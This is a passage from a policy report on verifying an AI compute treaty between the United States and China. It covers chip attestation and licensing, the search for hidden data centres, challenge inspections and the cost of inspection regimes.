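A chip could also sign records of its own use. In the simplest version, a counter adds up the chip's operations and the chip signs the total every hour. At the rate assumed earlier, an H100 would record about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, and a site with 100,000 of them would record 3.5 × 10^24. If the declared jobs accounted for only 2.5 × 10^24, the remaining 10^24 would be enough for a training run at the lowest proposed limit every day. Power meters give only a rough estimate of the operations performed,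 but a counter would be almost exact, provided nobody had altered it.

But a total does not show what the operations were for, because training and answering customers' questions use much the same arithmetic. To show their purpose, the chip would have to record which programs it ran and which models and data they used. Baker and colleagues would build on two existing features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing processes data in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. Approved software could then log traces of each job for confidential analysis.

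Baker and colleagues think that features inside the chip could eventually verify claims with smaller margins of error than any other method. But they list several unsolved problems, including how to recognise what a program does when its developers have disguised it. A government that wanted to hide a training run would have good reason to disguise the program.

### Licences that run out

Reports alone do not stop a forbidden run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licensing, which gives each chip a budget of operations. The chip counts its operations and shuts down or slows severely when the budget runs out. To continue, the owner must load a new licence signed by a central authority, and the chip checks the signature. Anyone who could forge that signature could use the chip without limit.

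The size of each chip's budget determines how much computing a government could do after expelling the inspectors. A budget of 10^21 operations would last an H100 about 29 days at the assumed rate, and a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations before any chip needed a new licence. Keeping such a site below 10^24 operations would mean limiting each chip's budget to 10^19, or about seven hours' work. Answering customers' questions uses up the same budget as training, so even a data centre that only answered questions would need new licences three or four times a day.

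The authority could also shut down a country's AI industry by not renewing its licences. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

### A second processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put a secure processor next to the AI chip to enforce rules the parties had agreed on. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. An enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The processor is programmable, so the parties could change the rules without replacing the hardware.

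Suppose governments agree to let more than 1,000 chips work together only on a declared training run. When an operator tries to connect another chip to a group of 1,000, the secure processors check for a declaration signed by the secretariat and block the connection if there is none. This would be a strong rule under a limit of 10^26 operations, because 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach that limit. But the processors would have to control every route by which data could leave the chips. Otherwise, several groups could exchange results over an ordinary network and train one model together.

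FlexHEG could establish more than a location check or a counter could, but it can enforce only rules that engineers can turn into a test. They can easily write a test for a limit on operations or connections, but not for a rule like "no dangerous models." Baker and colleagues leave open which technical rules would achieve what governments want.

### What exists in December 2026

Of these mechanisms, companies already use only chip identity checks and rough location checks. In December 2025, Nvidia presented monitoring software that customers could choose to install, and it became generally available in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. A program on the customer's computer sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. The system estimates location from this data and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*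 (2026).

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is small compared with the 700,000 H100 equivalents at Amazon's New Carlisle site alone. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse.

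The software also records how busy each chip is and how well the links between chips are working. These records could help a treaty secretariat detect a large training run, which keeps thousands of chips and their links busy for weeks. But the program that collects the data runs on the operator's machine, and a government could order the operator to alter the program.

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. When members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, they said the technology existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking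 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

The Act was close to passing in early December. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed its inclusion in the annual defence bill. This was the last approval it needed to be included, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet released the final text.

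The version of the Act that a House committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose audits instead of location signals, so the Act might produce better records without making any chip report on itself. Because the Act covers only exports, it would not help China check American compliance.

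In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed the more ambitious mechanisms (operation counters in the chip, attestation of jobs, FlexHEG and hardware-enforced licences) as needing further research and development. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years, assuming strong political will. The mechanisms that companies can deploy now help mainly against smuggling, but a treaty on training needs the ones that are not ready.

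### Who holds the keys and signs the updates

These systems also require trust in whoever runs them. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's own attestation service checks the chips' signed evidence, according to its developer guide. Nvidia also supplies the reference values for that check. The program on the customer's machine is open source, so customers can see what data it collects, but they still depend on Nvidia to decide whether the evidence is valid.

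If the American government wanted to cheat, it could pressure the chips' manufacturer. A dishonest manufacturer could certify keys that are not in real chips, so that a decoy can respond in place of a chip that has been moved elsewhere. It could also approve software that reports too few operations. Even if a chip reported accurately when it left the factory, whoever signs its updates could later change what it reports, and manufacturers have to keep issuing updates to fix faults.

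For American data centres, chip reports would therefore amount to a national account produced by a company instead of a ministry. The Chinese government would have the same power over Huawei's chips. Faking the reports would be harder than deleting lines from a register, because it would need skilled engineers inside the company, any of whom could reveal it. If the chips were also sold abroad, foreign researchers could take them apart and look for the weakness. But a company could put the weakness only in chips for its own country, and Alphabet and Amazon already design chips for their own data centres.

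### A smuggler and a state

Most current work on chip security is aimed at smugglers, who need a working chip and a profit on each sale. Security that costs more to defeat than a chip earns will stop most of them. But a government can keep the chips for years, have its best engineers open them in a laboratory, and does not need a profit.

If a government spent $1 billion on defeating the security of 100,000 chips, it would spend $10,000 per chip. The capital cost of New Carlisle is about $50,000 per H100 equivalent, so cheating would add about a fifth to the cost of the cluster. A method that required weeks of laboratory work on every chip would still be impractical at this scale. A flaw in the shared design would be far more useful, because the same method would work on all the chips.

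Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, states could probably get round both the features in chips and the devices attached to them. They also say that insecure chips may have to be replaced.

A government may be able to avoid reporting without defeating the chips' security, by disconnecting some chips and saying that they are broken or in a warehouse. If a country has a million chips and 1 per cent are offline at any time for ordinary reasons, 10,000 chips are not reporting. If those were H100s, they could perform 10^25 operations in a month. Chips that need a current licence to run would eventually stop when it expired, but if the chips only report their use, someone would have to visit the warehouse to check the government's claim.

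### Chips with no such feature

Older chips are a more immediate problem. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. But the cryptographic check of a chip's integrity works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to the developer news site daily.dev.

American export policy could keep those newer chips out of China. Another bill Scott backed would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200s that Washington still allows into China case by case do not support the check. Smuggled Blackwell chips do support it, but their owners have no reason to install Nvidia's software. Nvidia's system does not cover chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers.

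New rules would take years to change this. Suppose a country has a million chips without a reporting feature, and each year it retires 200,000 of them and buys 500,000 chips with the feature. After three years, the old chips would make up only about a fifth of the total, but 400,000 of them would remain. If they were H100s, they could together complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a week. The number of old chips matters much more for a treaty than their share, so governments would have to fit them with monitoring devices, destroy them or keep them under guard.

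### Designs that rivals could share

Supporters of hardware verification have answers to much of this. Baker and colleagues propose open, heavily reviewed designs for the parts of a chip that handle security. American and Chinese engineers could examine the same blueprint, and manufacturers would build it into their chips. Inspectors would then pick finished chips, scan their circuits and compare them with the blueprint. Researchers have not yet developed a reliable way to make that comparison. Even a perfect match would not rule out the altered silicon that Cankaya worries about, because a scan might not reveal it.

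The keys could be split between the two governments, so that a chip accepts an update only if it carries both an American and a Chinese signature. Neither side could then secretly approve software that underreports the chip's use. But an urgent repair would also need the rival's approval.

If the chips stop unless both governments sign their licences, either government can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If the chips keep running unless both governments agree to stop them, a cheating government will refuse to stop its own. Splitting the keys protects against secret changes, but the two governments would still have to settle whether the chips run during a deadlock.

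Enclosures can make physical tampering visible, although Baker and colleagues list designing them among the work still to do. Inspectors would also have to check them. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 enclosures, though inspectors could examine a random sample of a few hundred, as they would with the chips on a register. An enclosure that destroys its chips when tampered with needs fewer visits, but a fault could destroy expensive hardware, and a patient government might sacrifice some chips to learn how to open the rest.

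Retrofitting is the most promising answer for chips that already exist. An external device, such as the network taps that Cankaya proposes, does not require anyone to trust the chip's manufacturer, and both governments could examine it before installation. Scher and Thiergart expected that engineers could also retrofit one form of FlexHEG. Baker and colleagues say that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip. Workers would also have to install the devices correctly in every server while inspectors watched, and the inspectors would have to know where the servers are.

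### The work left for inspectors

A hardware scheme therefore needs a register before it can start. A signed message shows that a certain key is in use, but the secretariat needs a list of keys to notice when messages from one of them stop. The plan that Scher and Thiergart describe begins with owners' reports and physical inspections, or with monitoring at the chip factories. Routine checks could rely on the chips' own signals only after that. Nvidia itself will keep checking chips at customers' sites after it makes Fleet Intelligence compulsory.

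The signals could make those routine checks far more frequent. An inspector might examine 300 chips on a visit, while 100,000 chips could each answer a challenge every hour. Inspectors could then concentrate on the installation of new machines, randomly chosen enclosures and chips that had stopped answering.

With current chips, attestation would barely reduce the number of inspectors needed for a treaty between the United States and China, because a state might be able to forge the signatures. If open designs and enclosures survived years of attack by both countries' engineers, inspectors might visit a site a few times a year instead of living beside it. They would still need other evidence to find chips that were never on the list, because nobody would expect reports from them.

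## Who would find a data centre that a government never declared?

If a government secretly filled a disused factory with 100,000 unregistered H100s, inspectors would have no reason to visit and no secretariat would expect reports on the chips. Another country would have to find the site with its own national technical means, trace the purchases, or hear about it from an insider. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of an AI agreement to fail as developers learn to train dangerous models on fewer chips. They argue that controlling known chips and tracking new ones would cost more, but finding hidden ones would become impossible.

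### What shows from above

A data hall looks much like a warehouse from orbit, and analysts recognise it mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat requires rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on a building that small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do.

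Their conclusion rests on one test of a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built in 2025 to pick out data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. But recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. If the program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, a search of two million buildings would produce 2,000 false alarms.

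The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a more doubtful assessment, warning that even very large data centres may look too generic for analysts to find unless they already know the location. Epoch AI's public search starts from news, rumours and databases. According to the news site 404 Media, Epoch AI accepts that some sites are too obscure to appear in any of these, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together have a lot of computing power.

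The size of the site matters so much because a smaller one is both harder to see and slower. At the rate assumed throughout, the trade-off looks like this:

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW or more | Large arrays of towers or chillers | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW or more | Towers or chillers, odd on a small building | 3 days | 9½ months |
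| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's or supermarket's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 9½ months | 79 years |

Satellites could therefore help a great deal in verifying a limit of 10^26 operations, because a site small enough to escape Clymer's program would need most of a year or longer to exceed it. But if the limit were 10^24, a data centre in a building that looks like a supermarket could exceed it in a month.

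These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. A careful government would put the chillers indoors, pipe the heat into a river, or choose a factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips.

### Electricity and heat

Unlike most buildings, a training cluster draws nearly as much power at three in the morning as at noon. An electricity company could notice this in its records, but it would answer to the government that is cheating. A steady load of 10 megawatts in those records could also belong to a paper mill, a large hospital or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines.

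A government could hide a larger cluster's power use within that of a larger electricity customer, such as an aluminium smelter. A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year uses about 800 megawatts. If the government quietly shut down a sixth of it, the spare electricity could run 100,000 H100s, and the power lines outside would look the same. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state may not need the grid, because the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate low hundreds of megawatts.

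Practically all of this electricity turns into heat, which a government can spread out but not eliminate. SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, released a thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows its cooling systems and substations operating, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. A similar image could reveal that a supposedly closed factory is giving off heat. But this mine's location was already known, and the best-known mine in Rockdale consumes 700 megawatts, several times as much as the hidden cluster would.

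*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme way to disperse a data centre's heat, by putting 100,000 H100s on the seabed. At about 35 metres, the depth of today's underwater data centres, even a modest current would keep the warming at the surface within natural variation. A floating microphone could detect the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But it would usually have to be inside the host country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast, and wind farms and ships' generators hum at the same pitch.

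Even so, Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a poor hiding place. Meta's training run for one of its Llama 3 models, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and technicians can't easily replace a faulty cable under water. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cable that such a site needs, so other countries could watch those ships. A mine would be easier to maintain. An ordinary industrial building would be easiest, since servers could arrive by lorry and staff could come to work without attracting attention.

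### Orders, deliveries and staff

Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Satellite images are most useful before roofs cover the foundations and halls. Converting an existing building is faster, and less of the work is visible from above. xAI says it set up its first 100,000-chip cluster in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days.

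Equipment purchases could also reveal an undeclared data centre. A data centre needs transformers, chillers, switches and optical cables as well as chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest asking the suppliers for their records. Governments can be open even about military purchases. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. But a secret project would not advertise for bids and would probably buy through front companies.

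Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how much such a trail reveals. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press reports for nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, a little under half of the smuggled chips left a public trace. The evidence can also come late, as it did with the alleged Super Micro scheme, worth $2.5 billion according to Fortune (2026), which came to light only after servers had left for China. Even evidence that chips reached China doesn't show which building they are in.

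Specialists are hard to replace and therefore worth watching. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. A government today could avoid leaving such a gap by letting its engineers keep their jobs at a declared laboratory, publish old results and work on the secret cluster part-time. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor where AI researchers work.

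Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, would reveal little about the training, because the chips exchange their data over cables inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect only modest outside traffic, such as software updates, and the operator can carry those in on a drive. Officials still have to discuss budgets and deliveries, and a rival might intercept those conversations or break into a supplier's computers. No public estimate can capture how often this would work, because intelligence services keep that secret.

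### Somebody talks

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether an AI company could hide a sudden jump in ability, points out that leaks become more likely as more people know the secret and as the secret becomes more alarming. Suppose that 500 people understand what the data centre is for, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a foreign government in any year. The chance that at least one talks in a given year is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 per cent. If the guards and electricians believe they work at a weather-forecasting centre and only 100 people know its real purpose, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

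Five of the eight proposals include protection for whistleblowers. A national law would offer them little protection when the government itself is breaking the agreement, since it also controls the police and the courts. An engineer who wants to report such a government needs a safe way to reach foreign officials and a country that will take in the engineer's whole family.

Informants can also lie. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used the story to argue for war in 2003, and Curveball later admitted inventing it. Human sources are probably the best way to learn what happens inside an ordinary-looking building, but a rival would want to see the building before acting on their word.

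### When 79 per cent becomes 50

No single method is reliable, so analysts would combine several. Assume, purely as an illustration, that in any year satellites have a 30 per cent chance of exposing the factory, informants 40 per cent and purchasing records 50 per cent. If the three are independent, all of them fail only when each one does:

chance of detection = 1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.79

Two such years would raise the figure to 96 per cent. For comparison, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the IAEA aims in its safeguards modelling for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting significant diversions.

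But the three methods are not independent if one government can suppress them all. The same security service could choose a building with cooling towers, vet the staff and set up the front companies. Suppose that half the governments that try this are careless, and that satellites, informants and purchasing records catch them with chances of 60, 80 and 100 per cent. The other half are careful and defeat all three methods. The average chances are still 30, 40 and 50 per cent, but together the methods catch only the careless half, so the combined chance is 50 per cent, the same as for purchasing records alone. A second year of searching would not raise it, because the first year catches every careless government and the careful ones escape again.

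Real cases will lie between these two. A rival can move closer to 79 per cent by relying on evidence that the suspect does not control, such as foreign suppliers' books or its own satellites. Outsiders who depend on commercial images can lose their evidence more easily. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) describes how pressure from the American government led private companies to restrict images of the Middle East for much of 2026. China has its own satellites, but a small country that wanted to check on an American site might not be able to buy images of it.

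### How much time a cheat needs

If the 79 per cent is spread evenly over the year, the chance of detection in any one month is about 12 per cent. A government that builds a new site over two years will probably be detected before it switches on the first chip. One that converts a factory in four months and then trains for one month, long enough for 10^26 operations, has a slightly better than even chance of finishing unnoticed. Both estimates assume that the detection methods are independent and that the government takes no special care to hide the site.

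The most detailed public estimate of a covert project comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who in July 2026 published a scenario in which the United States and China put their chips into data centres that both can audit. In the discussion of *Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they estimated that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone later finds the chips.

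*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, predicts that the two countries would trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips through sales records and the large size of most data centres. Public researchers have located far fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them. Governments should do much better, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and could not demand anyone's records, but the 98.5 per cent figure is untested because nobody has attempted such a search.

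According to the essay, the forecasters calculate that the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and so give its owner a decisive advantage. Their best guess is that cutting compute to a tenth makes this process six times slower, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower, and would need 12 years for work that takes a well-equipped rival four months. At the ends of the range, it would need 4 years or 21. The forecasters say they remain very uncertain about covert projects.

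A decade would give intelligence services plenty of time to find an undeclared data centre, but the reference agreement is meant to provide warning, which requires finding it much sooner. A cluster of 1.5 million H100s could complete an undeclared run of 10^26 operations in two days and one of 10^27 in less than three weeks. Whether detection comes soon enough depends on which of these runs the two governments want to prevent.

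More efficient training helps a cheating government in either case. If methods improve threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, the work of 100,000 H100s will need only about 11,000 after two years. Scher and Thiergart also note that chips perform about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. Together, these trends would cut the site's power from 130 megawatts to 27 after one year and to less than 6 after two, which is too small for Clymer's program to recognise. A government that couldn't get chips newer than H100s would still need about 14 megawatts after two years.

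A government could also divide the chips among ten small sites. Each would be harder to notice, but the government would have to keep all ten hidden. If a rival had a 10 per cent chance of finding any given site in a year, it would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one.

### Asking to look inside

Inspectors usually have to visit a suspected site to settle the suspicion. In a challenge inspection, one party names a place in another's territory and inspectors go there at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest version. Its executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, and the host must let the team into the site no later than 108 hours after it arrives in the country. The host can use managed access to cover equipment or limit the team to randomly chosen rooms. No member has ever requested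 such an inspection, partly because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing and invites an accusation in return.

Those 108 hours would matter less at a data centre than at a laboratory. The factory's 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers weighing about 130 kg each, or 1,600 tonnes in total, and a rival watching the gates would almost certainly see the 80 lorries needed to move them. Finding the chips would prove that the register was false, but inspectors might not learn what the chips had computed, because the operator could have wiped the disks and carried the finished model out in a briefcase.

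A government can also refuse inspections. Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria in September 2007, and American officials said it was a secret reactor. Syria let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found traces of uranium, and Syria never let them return. The agency's board took until June 2011 to report Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often honest governments refuse. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance the factory hides a cluster, and that a cheat would always refuse entry. If an honest government would turn inspectors away half the time to protect military secrets, a refusal raises the rival's suspicion only to 18 per cent. If good rules for managed access meant an honest government would refuse just 5 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise it to 69 per cent. Teague and colleagues similarly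 argue that a state that rejected a treaty clause on underwater microphones would draw attention to its coast.

Governments are likely to limit these visits. In 1963 the United States wanted about seven inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. According to War on the Rocks, each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

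### What a list of declared sites adds

A good register is much more valuable when inspections are limited. Suppose satellite analysts flag 400 buildings in a country as possible large data centres, one of which is the secret cluster. With seven inspections and no other clue, inspectors have less than a 2 per cent chance of choosing it. If the government has declared 370 of the buildings, only 30 remain unexplained, and the chance rises to 23 per cent. Inspectors can use the register to decide which buildings to leave until later, even though the secret site is not on it.

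A case in Memphis shows how a declared figure can make a photograph more useful as evidence. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In spring 2025 campaigners hired an aeroplane to photograph the site, and the pictures showed 35 turbines. Without the permit figure, the pictures would have shown only that the site used a lot of gas. The comparison led to public complaints, and xAI began to remove the extra turbines.

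To help inspectors find an undeclared data centre, the list has to cover every large data centre, including those that banks and mobile phone companies run without AI chips. Any that were left out would be unexplained buildings too. The European Union's energy reporting would suit this purpose better than a register of AI chips alone, if operators complied with it. A government could still list a secret cluster as a bank's computer centre, but inspectors would then have a signed statement about a specific address and, if the treaty let them visit declared sites, a right to check it.

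The comparison becomes stronger over time because satellite images are much better at showing changes than at identifying finished buildings. The parties could photograph each other's territory when the agreement starts, then ask for an entry for each new hall or substation that could be part of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if new chips can no longer reach unregistered owners, inspectors only have to find the hidden chips that existed at the start. But this method is worst at finding those chips, because a cluster already running inside a plausible factory would be in the first pictures and the building would not need to change.

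## What would each arrangement cost, and who would have to pay?

The search for undeclared sites would rely mostly on satellites and intelligence services that governments already pay for. Checking the declared sites would be a new expense, and the cost of nuclear safeguards gives a first idea of its size. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million a year, or roughly $200 million, to nuclear verification. That is 39 per cent of the agency's €436.1 million regular operating budget for 2026. The rest pays for administration and for work on nuclear power, safety, medicine and farming.

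In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. At the current budget, that workload costs about €57,000 per activity, or €130,000 a year per location. These averages include laboratories and analysts as well as visits. They leave out voluntary contributions, which made up 34.7 per cent of the agency's total revenue in 2025, according to the G77 (2026), a group of developing countries.

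The first draft of the 2026–27 budget included an increase for inflation. Member states agreed instead to keep the budget at the same number of euros, which cut €51 million from the plan over two years. Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards have reached a record.

### Costs that the IAEA does not pay

The IAEA's budget does not cover the ministries that keep national accounts or the plant workers who weigh, sample and count the material. Under the model agreement of the early 1970s, the state and the IAEA each pay their own expenses. The IAEA pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request, but it refunds a state's unusual expenses only if it agreed beforehand to do so. The operator at Tokai spent $100 million tracking down plutonium stuck in its equipment, about half of what the IAEA now budgets for a year of verification worldwide.

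Ungerer's 1971 argument that national accounts would save the agency money was therefore partly an argument for making states and companies pay instead. But national accounts would also save some money overall, because a plutonium plant has to measure its material anyway, for safety and for its customers, and a second set of accountants would repeat the work. The owner of a data centre also needs a list of its chips for repairs, insurance and tax. Sending a copy to a ministry would add little to the owner's costs, though the ministry would need new staff to check it.

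### Members who pay late

IAEA rules require members to pay their dues within 30 days of the agency's request, or by the first day of the financial year if that is later. Many members miss this deadline. By November 2025, the agency's director general had warned of a serious cash shortage (EU, 2025). By May 2026, members owed €124.2 million in contributions, which the EU (2026) put at nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. That sum would have paid for almost nine months of nuclear verification.

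In June the director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency could fund its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid their contributions, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

The International Atomic Energy Agency was still inspecting Iran's Bushehr power plant in September, but its financial crisis continued, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). The column blames the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of the annual budget and increasingly pay late. The only penalty is that a member loses its vote once it is more than two years in arrears, so a government can withhold its money for many months without penalty.

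Other inspectors have the same funding problem. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, Washington was reportedly limiting its funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies, although the State Department had said that they directly advance American security. In November the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mostly because of missing American payments, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). It planned to pause operations in December and might have to stop destroying banned munitions in Syria.

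The United States and China can easily afford these sums, but even an inspectorate that is cheap for its members can run out of money. Neither country has much to gain from fewer nuclear inspections of its own plants, because nuclear-weapon states face few of them. Under the reference agreement, though, the two main payers would also be the two inspected states. A government that wanted fewer visits to its data centres could pay late, which would look like an ordinary budget dispute and cause far less alarm than expelling the inspectors.

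Donors can fill a funding gap with voluntary contributions, but they decide what the money is for. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs* lists $95 million for the IAEA in an American account. According to Pearls and Irritations, this kind of funding can give donors too much influence over an agency's priorities. In an AI agreement, Washington might offer extra money for inspections in China while not paying its regular dues, which would also fund inspections in Texas.

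A cash reserve gives some protection against missed payments. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising its reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the EU supports this. That would be about €37 million, less than a third of the amount outstanding in May. If the joint secretariat held one month's spending in reserve and two members each paid half its budget, it could keep running for two months after one of them stopped paying.

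### The price of watching twenty data centres

Nobody yet sells most of the equipment for monitoring AI data centres, so any cost estimate has to assume prices. Suppose the agreement covers twenty declared sites, ten in each country, with 100,000 H100s each. New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100 equivalent to build. At that price, each site would cost $5 billion, and all twenty would cost $100 billion. If the sites last five years, their owners would spend an average of $20 billion a year on them, excluding electricity.

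The table spreads equipment and development costs over the same five years. Every figure in its second column is an assumption, chosen to give a sense of scale. National officials and company staff cost $200,000 a year each. Foreign inspectors and analysts cost $300,000 each because they need housing, travel and interpreters.

| Arrangement | Assumptions | Cost per year | Share of the sites' $20 billion |
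|---|---|---|---|
| National register with outside checks | 150 officials, 100 company staff, 30 foreign auditors | $59 million | 0.3% |
| Resident inspectors | 20 inspectors per site, 200 analysts, $5 million of cameras, seals and meters per site | $200 million | 1% |
| Network taps and recomputation | $20,000 of equipment per rack of 32 chips, checking computers worth 2% of each site, $1 billion for development, 1% of computing time lost | $1.05 billion | 5% |
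| Chips that report on their own use | $500 of added security per chip, $1 billion for development, 50 inspectors, chips 1% slower | $615 million | 3% |

Each site would need about 20 resident inspectors, because there are four posts to fill and it takes about five people to keep one occupied day and night. Each government would bring its own checking computer with 1 per cent of the site's capacity, so the two computers would amount to 2 per cent. Resident inspectors, recomputation and reporting chips all need a register to work from, so the cost of the register has to be added to theirs. A register, resident inspectors and recomputation would together cost about $1.3 billion a year, or 6.5 per cent of what the sites cost.

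Lost computing time could affect the total far more than errors in the staffing figures. If the register and the resident inspectors needed twice as many people, the total would rise by about $240 million. samdorey estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, excluding its disks, would take 43 minutes. If every machine at the twenty sites stopped for that long each day, the owners would lose 3 per cent of their computing, worth $600 million a year. A weekly 24-hour wipe that included the disks would cost them a seventh of their computing, or almost $2.9 billion a year. Negotiators who want to keep costs down should therefore look first at how often machines have to stop.

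Delay is expensive for the same reason. A $5 billion site that opens a month late loses a sixtieth of its five-year life, worth about $83 million. Resident inspection of that site, including its share of the analysts, would cost $10 million a year. A month spent waiting for inspectors to approve the cabling would therefore cost the operator about as much as eight years of inspection. Installing the devices during construction would avoid much of this delay, but data centres already in operation would have to stop some machines to install them.

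The cost of reporting chips depends on how soon governments want them. The estimate assumes that owners buy them when they would have bought new chips anyway. If the parties replaced all two million existing chips at once, at an assumed $25,000 each, they would spend $50 billion, about eighty times the yearly figure in the table. Waiting would save nearly all of that money, but inspectors would get no reports from the older chips until they were replaced, which would take years.

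Monitoring looks even cheaper when compared with the cost of the largest real sites. New Carlisle cost $35 billion, enough to fund the IAEA's nuclear verification for about 175 years at its present budget. Twenty sites of that size would cost $700 billion, or $140 billion a year over five years. The number of taps and checking computers would grow with the number of chips, but the number of gates to watch would grow much more slowly. If resident inspectors still cost $200 million a year, they would add 0.14 per cent to the $140 billion.

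### Sending the bill to the operators

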